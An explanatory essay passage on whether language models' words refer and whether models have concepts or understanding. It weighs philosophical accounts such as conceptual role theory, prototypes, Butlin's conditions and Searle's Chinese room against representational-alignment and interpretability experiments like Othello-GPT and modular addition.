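Coelho Mollo and Millière consider a model's internal states as well as its words, and they require more than a causal history. A state that is about dogs must be connected to dogs by a chain of causes, and it must also be capable of misrepresenting them. The chain can be long. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because they have heard or read about it. Coelho Mollo and Millière see language models as another link in such chains.

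A representation can be wrong because it has a function. Evolution selected certain cells in the visual cortex to detect edges, so a cell that fires when there is no edge is in error. Learning can also create functions. A language model first learns to predict the next word, but a prediction is correct if it matches the text, even when the text is false. If a fairy tale contains the sentence "Dogs lay eggs," the correct prediction after "Dogs lay" is "eggs."

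Later training can give a model a standard of correctness that depends on the world. Developers often have people rank a model's answers, partly by whether they are true, and adjust the model to produce the kind of answer that people rank highly. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this gives the model the function of producing true statements. If it then outputs "dogs lay eggs", it fails at that function because the sentence is false of dogs. Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest, more tentatively, that a prompt with worked examples can set such a standard for the duration of one task.

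On this account, a model can agree with vision models without its words referring to anything. BERT, GPT-2 and OPT matched vision models well in Li and colleagues' experiments, but they had learned only to predict text, which makes them poor candidates for reference. Coelho Mollo and Millière consider CLIP a poor candidate too, although it connects photographs of dogs directly with the word "dog". Its training rewards it for recognising which picture and caption belong together in the data, whether or not the caption is true.

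A weakness of the argument from human rankings is that people usually rank answers by what they already believe, without examining a dog. If most of them believed that dogs see only in black and white, training would reward a model for repeating the mistake. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that a representation can often be wrong and still have its function, as when prey animals react to predators that aren't there. But it is unclear whether the model's function is to state the truth about dogs or to say what people will approve of. The disjunction problem arises again because the two nearly always coincide in training.

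It would be clearer that a model's words refer to things if its training depended on those things. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe an agent in a virtual room that hears an object called a "dax" and then earns a reward only if it picks up the right object when told to. They see little doubt that the agent's word refers, at least to things in that virtual world. There would be a similar case for saying that a robot's words refer to real things if it learned to fetch the dog's lead and failed whenever it brought something else. Attaching a language model to a robot would not be enough, because the model has to learn from the robot's successes and failures.

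*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what such success would achieve if it is not evidence that the model understands language. One answer is that the model's statements about dogs could be true or false regardless of how a reader interpreted them. Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only this. They point out that the cells that detect edges also represent something, without understanding what an edge is.

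## What it takes to have a concept and to understand

Even if a model's word "dog" refers to dogs, we can still ask whether the model has a concept of dogs, whether another model has the same concept, and whether either understands anything.

Whether two systems have the same concept, whether either has a concept at all, and how much either understands are separate questions. Two identical thermometers agree perfectly, but neither has a concept of heat. A child and a vet both have a concept of a dog, although the vet connects dogs with hundreds of things the child has never heard of. A person can also have the concept of a black hole and understand very little about black holes. A score for representational alignment compares two systems, so it bears most directly on whether they have the same concept. Whether it also bears on having a concept or understanding depends on what a concept is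 and what understanding requires.

### A place in a network of inferences

Bender and Koller argue that their octopus lacks meaning because it has no contact with the things people talk about. In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) reply that this argument assumes reference determines meaning. People understand "aphid-sized accordion", although no such thing exists. They also understand "postage stamp" in a way that no collection of stamps could determine, since they can imagine stamps made of clear glass or too small to see. Something is a stamp roughly because someone pays for it and attaches it to a letter so that the letter will be delivered.

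Conceptual role theory holds that a concept gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts. In physics, for example, F = ma fixes how force, mass and acceleration depend on one another without defining each separately, and people can use it without knowing what force ultimately is. A model would have part of the concept of a dog if it could infer from "Rex is a dog" that Rex is an animal and needs feeding. Piantadosi and Hill think text can teach such relations because people's concepts shaped the text, much as the moon's movements reveal gravity because gravity produced them. They treat reference and appearance as optional parts of a concept's role. On this view, the octopus has some parts of the concept of a coconut but lacks others, so having a concept is a matter of degree.

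Piantadosi and Hill count the geometry of embeddings as evidence that language models have the right relations, and cite Abdou and colleagues' work on colour. But distance represents inference poorly, partly because it is the same in both directions. If Rex is a dog, he is an animal, but he could be an animal without being a dog. Opposites such as "hot" and "cold" can also have similar embeddings because they occur in similar sentences, although they support opposite conclusions. Representational alignment can therefore show that two models group things similarly, but testing whether they support the same inferences requires a separate test. MAE, which only restores missing patches of photographs, has no evident way to infer that a dog needs feeding. On this account, it has much less of the concept than a language model, however closely their representations align.

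Conceptual role theory also makes it difficult to say when two systems have the same concept. If every connection counts, someone who thinks dogs are dangerous has a different concept from someone who doesn't. Requiring only similar roles avoids this, but the theory must then specify which connections matter most. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* argues that even meanings based on inference need some link to the world, which is another difficulty for the theory. Pointing at an animal and saying "this is a cat" connects perception with language, and other links lead from language to action. Piantadosi and Hill can accept that such links enrich a concept, but they hold that a concept can have meaning without them.

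### A prototype built from examples

In the 1970s, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that people consider some members of a category better examples than others. A robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. On one influential interpretation, a concept is a prototype, a summary of what typical members are like, so an animal counts as a dog if it is similar enough to the dog prototype. Koepke and colleagues cite Rosch as a critic of the idea that each category has a single Platonic ideal.

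Alignment between language and vision models is most relevant to the prototype account of concepts. The average embedding of many dog photographs is nearly a prototype, and the models' representations align much better on such averages than on individual pictures. However, researchers calculate the averages, so the alignment doesn't show that either model uses a prototype.

A better test would compare which dogs each model treats as typical. Typicality could be measured by the cosine between a particular dog's embedding and the average embedding for all dogs in the same model. Suppose a vision model ranks four breeds from most to least typical as Labrador, spaniel, bulldog and chihuahua, and a language model swaps the spaniel and the bulldog. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings is then 1 − (6 × 2)/(4 × 15) = 0.8. If each model also made more mistakes about less typical dogs,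 that would suggest typicality affects what the models do.

People's concepts must include more than prototypes. People count a three-legged dog that never barks as a dog, but not a lifelike robot, because they also care about what an animal is and where it came from. The philosopher Edouard Machery concludes that "concept" covers three kinds of knowledge, usually identified as prototypes, remembered examples and theories, and that psychologists should stop using the word. Pino and Aguilera (2018) dispute his proposal in *Machery's alternative to concepts and the problem of content*. If Machery is right, two models could share a prototype of a dog but have nothing in common in their theories of dogs, and there would be no single answer to whether they share "the concept".

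### Recombining thoughts

A typical pet fish is a goldfish, which is neither a typical pet nor a typical fish. Prototypes therefore don't explain how people combine concepts, an ability the philosopher Gareth Evans considered essential to thought. His generality constraint requires that anyone who can think that the dog is wet and the cat is asleep can also think that the dog is asleep and the cat is wet.

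The philosopher Elisabeth Camp distinguishes a weaker and a stronger way to meet this requirement. An animal might meet only the weaker version, representing a fruit as blue only when a blue fruit is in front of it. A more capable thinker meets the stronger version by forming the thought without that prompt and using it to work something out. A vision-only model can meet the weaker version at best, since it produces an embedding of a blue dog only when it receives a picture of one. A language model comes closer to the stronger version, since it can write about a blue dog that no one has described to it and infer how people would react.

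Most alignment scores reveal little about this ability. "A dog chases a cat" and "a cat chases a dog" use the same words. Two models could place both sentences near other scenes with pets and score well, even if neither model distinguished the chaser from the chased. The scrambled captions used by He and colleagues are a weak test of this, because scrambling also makes the text strange. A more informative test would swap the roles in ordinary sentences and check whether a map fitted on other material still matches each picture to the right sentence.

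*Distinctively Human* explains Nicholas Shea's view that a concept is a single mental representation with two roles. It combines with other representations in language-like thoughts, and it acts as a "plug and play" device that connects to the senses, movement and emotion. The thought that the dog is wet can therefore call up the look and smell of a wet dog.

This is close to what people usually mean by having one concept for both the word and the sight of a dog. A language-only model has something like the word side of that concept, and a vision-only model has something like the sight side. Researchers can fit a rotation that links the two sides, but neither model learned to use that link. Alignment is therefore evidence that such a connection would be easy to build, not that it already exists. In *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, Shea leaves open whether AI systems will soon be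 able to combine different kinds of representation into a picture of a whole situation, or whether this is far beyond them.

### What a system is for

In 2021, the philosopher Patrick Butlin asked what a machine would need in order to share people's concepts. His first condition is that the machine can represent the things those concepts are about, which requires that its function have something to do with them. His second is that it can recombine its representations, as Evans required.

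Butlin thought that GPT-3, which learned only to continue text, failed the first condition. It could answer many trivia questions correctly, but he attributed this to true sentences often being likely ones. A medical chatbot could meet the condition even if it processed only text, because its job would be to find out what is wrong with a patient, and it would fail at that job if it mistook a harmless rash for a dangerous one. By the same reasoning, a veterinary chatbot could represent dogs. Developers now train most language models to be assistants, so the line between a language model and a chatbot is less clear than it was in 2021.

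A machine that can represent dogs also needs to share people's concept of them. Butlin argues that it can acquire that concept through language, for example by deferring to other speakers, as people do with words such as "beech". If a chatbot called a pen mark on someone's skin a tattoo and the user corrected it, the chatbot should change how it uses the word.

Butlin separates a concept from a conception, which is the information someone associates with the concept. Two people can have very different conceptions of dogs and still share the concept. Alignment scores compare something more like conceptions. On this account, two models could score low and still share the concept, or score high without either having it. OPT-30B and MAE align fairly well, but both would fail Butlin's first condition because neither learned a task that concerns dogs themselves.

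### The Chinese room

A system might have a concept of dogs and still understand little about them. John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment, published in 1980, is meant to show that running a program is never enough for understanding. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook. People pass in questions written in Chinese. He follows the rules for manipulating the characters and passes out answers that a native speaker might have written, but he still doesn't understand Chinese.

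Some critics reply that the whole system understands Chinese, even though the man doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do everything in his head, and still not understand Chinese. The robot reply is closer to the experiments with language and vision models. Its defenders argue that if the program controlled a robot with cameras and limbs, its symbol for "dog" would be connected to dogs. Searle objected that the cameras would only send the man more symbols, and he wouldn't need to know that they came from cameras.

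Connecting a vision model to a language model with a rotation is a modest version of what the robot reply proposes, and Searle's objection still applies. The man in the Chinese room would receive one more table for turning one list of numbers into another. If Searle is right, even a perfect alignment score is irrelevant to understanding. But his argument would rule out understanding in any program, whatever its structure, so we can't use it to work out which structures matter if he is wrong. Someone who thinks the whole system can understand still has to explain which kinds of organisation give a system understanding.

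Researchers remain divided over whether language models can understand language. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of researchers in language processing agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense, and a 2023 review by Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer that describes the field as split. It also cites Ellie Pavlick's view that researchers should settle the question by studying models' representations and not by thought experiments alone. David Chalmers, a philosopher of mind, argued in 2023 that a being with no senses could in principle think. If he is right, a language model's lack of senses does not by itself rule out understanding, though this doesn't show that any language model understands.

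Understanding what dogs are is also different from the experience of seeing one. In a thought experiment by Frank Jackson, a scientist called Mary knows all the physical facts about colour but has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room. She could understand the sentence "rashes are typically red" without knowing what seeing red is like. The alignment experiments don't measure experience, so the degree of agreement between a vision model and a language model, whether high or low, is not evidence about whether a dog looks like anything to either of them.

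### Signs of understanding inside a model

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, start from the idea that understanding something means grasping how its parts are connected. They distinguish three levels at which a model might do this.

Conceptual understanding connects different appearances of one thing. A model would have a conceptual understanding of dogs if one internal feature responded to "puppy", "man's best friend" and a photograph of a spaniel, and its strongest responses were all to dogs. Beckmann and Queloz add that the feature must help produce the model's behaviour, as the Golden Gate Bridge feature did in Claude.

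At the next level, a model connects concepts into facts and tracks changes. The main example is Othello-GPT, a small network trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. One move can turn over many pieces, so the list doesn't directly show which player holds a square. Researchers trained simple classifiers to read the state of each square from the network's internal activity, and these were almost always right. When the researchers altered this internal record of the board, the network produced moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one. The network had therefore formed a usable record of the board from text alone. But Othello has only 64 squares and fixed rules, and a record of its board is much simpler than a record of what dogs are like and what they are doing.

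At the highest level, which Beckmann and Queloz call principled understanding, a model finds a rule that unites many facts. Their example is a network that learned to add numbers on a loop of 113, like hours on a clock face. On this loop, 55 + 71 = 13, because 126 is 13 more than 113. The network first memorised its training examples and did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, it became almost perfect on new sums. It had come to represent each number as an angle and to add numbers by adding their angles. Leaving aside some weighting, the score it gave to a possible answer c for the sum a + b was

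score(c) = Σ cos(2πf(a + b − c)/113)

where the sum runs over five frequencies f, each of which sets how quickly the numbers go around a circle. For the correct answer, every cosine is 1, so the score is 5. A wrong answer may do almost as well at one frequency but does worse at others. For c = 14, the cosine is 0.998 at f = 1 but −0.61 at f = 40.

This is strong evidence that the network did more than memorise, although calling it understanding depends on accepting Beckmann and Queloz's definition. They also warn that large language models contain a "motley mix" of mechanisms working in parallel, from general rules to memorised phrases. One such model contains a circuit that follows the logical form of an argument, but other mechanisms can outweigh it, so the model is less likely to accept a valid argument about apples if its premises are absurd. Likewise, a model could contain a sound representation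 of dogs but still answer a question about them from a memorised phrase.

### Different insides, same behaviour

If a system can understand dogs without arranging its representations of them as another system does, alignment is not necessary for understanding. For example, take two idealised versions of the addition network, one using only f = 1 and the other only f = 2. For every sum, both give the highest score to the correct answer. In the first, the nearest neighbours of 13 are 12 and 14. In the second, the numbers go around the circle twice as fast, so the nearest neighbours of 13 are 69 and 70. With k = 2, the mutual nearest-neighbour score between the two networks is 0, although they follow the same principle and always agree on the answer.

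Two experiments with trained networks also separate behaviour from internal structure. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares small networks that each draw a single image. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and returns that pixel's colour, so the image shows the network's output for every possible input. One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where people evolved images by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. The researchers trained another in the usual way to draw exactly the same image.

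The outputs were identical, but the internal parts were very different. The Picbreeder network tended to keep separate aspects of the image in separate parts, while the conventionally trained one split single aspects into redundant pieces and mixed them with others. This difference affected how well the networks could be modified. When Kumar and colleagues varied the connections, networks closer to the Picbreeder kind were much better at producing meaningful variations of the image. The researchers suspect that large models have the same weakness as the conventionally trained network, but networks that draw one picture are weak evidence about models that process millions of texts or photographs.

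Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, tested networks on images of handwritten digits in which each digit had its own background colour. One network had learned to identify the digits by colour and another by shape, and both classified more than 98% of these images correctly. This doesn't show that both understand digits, since the first would fail if the colours were changed. Matching behaviour on a narrow test is therefore weak evidence of a shared concept.

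Smith and colleagues also showed that stitching can connect networks that represent entirely different things. They used a trained connecting layer to join the early layers of a network trained on plain patches of colour to the late layers of one trained on grey digits. The combined network sorted the colours with 100% accuracy, compared with 99% for the digit network on its own task. Stitching still worked when they replaced the early layers with ten clusters of random numbers, because the connecting layer only had to assign ten clusters to ten outputs, whatever the clusters stood for. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* attributes this to ordinary stitching not accounting for which changes in the input each network ignores. A network that goes by colour, for example, ignores changes in shape.

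This is a serious reason not to treat successful translation as evidence of shared content, but it applies less to Li and colleagues' dictionary. The connecting layer was fitted with examples from all ten classes, whereas the dictionary's rotation worked for categories not used to fit it, which would not happen with random clusters.

Differences between people are further evidence that having a concept doesn't require close alignment. Blind and sighted people disagree about which animals have similar colours, and it would be odd to conclude that blind people have no concept of an elephant. Sighted people also differ from one another. But there is probably a limit to how much two systems can differ. If someone consistently grouped dogs with spoons and thunder, and expected them to behave alike, we would doubt that they meant dogs. Dogs resemble wolves in ways that help with guesses about unfamiliar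 animals, so any system that guesses well will probably have to treat the two as similar in some respects. This supports requiring rough agreement in how systems use their concepts, but not a minimum alignment score for the embeddings of one layer, because later layers can undo stretching in how those embeddings are arranged.

### Structure without understanding

Alignment is not sufficient for understanding. If someone prints the table of distances between a vision model's embeddings on a sheet of paper, RSA between the model and the paper is exactly 1, but the paper understands nothing. The paper holds only the printed items, while the model can place a new photograph among the old ones. The evidence of understanding therefore comes from what the model can do, not from the RSA score.

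A structure can also be present inside a working model without the model relying on it. Beckmann and Queloz found that the directions Othello-GPT uses for neighbouring squares are close together and roughly reproduce the grid of the board, but they caution that they didn't test whether the network uses this grid. Earlier researchers had found a weaker trace of it even in random transformations of the moves, so the method may produce part of the pattern. There is much better evidence that the network uses its record of individual squares, because changing that record changed the network's moves.

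The same test would help with dogs. Researchers could move "dog" closer to "cat" inside a language model without changing the rest of the arrangement, then check whether the model's conclusions about dogs became more like its conclusions about cats. If they did, the model would be using the similarity structure to reason about dogs. If its conclusions did not change, even perfect agreement with a vision model on that structure would be little evidence of understanding. The accounts differ in what else they would require.

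| Account | What would count as evidence for dogs | What alignment adds |
|---|---|---|
| A concept is a place in a network of inferences | The model draws the right conclusions about dogs, and they change together when it learns a new fact | Evidence of similar groupings, but not of the inferences |
| A concept is a prototype | The model treats typical dogs as typical and makes more errors on unusual ones | Fairly direct evidence of a shared prototype, if the model uses it |
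| A concept is an ability to recombine thoughts | The model handles new combinations and distinguishes "dog chases cat" from "cat chases dog" | Little, unless the test items differ only in how their parts combine |
| A concept links thought with the senses (Shea) | One internal state serves both reasoning about dogs and recognising them | Evidence that such a link would be easy to add |
| A concept needs a suitable function and a shared language (Butlin) | Mistakes about dogs count as failures at the system's job, and it accepts correction from speakers | Almost none |
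| Understanding takes more than a program (Searle) | No fact about the program would be enough | None |
| Understanding is a grasp of connections (Beckmann and Queloz) | Internal states unite facts about dogs, and changing these states changes the answers as predicted | A clue about where to look for such states |
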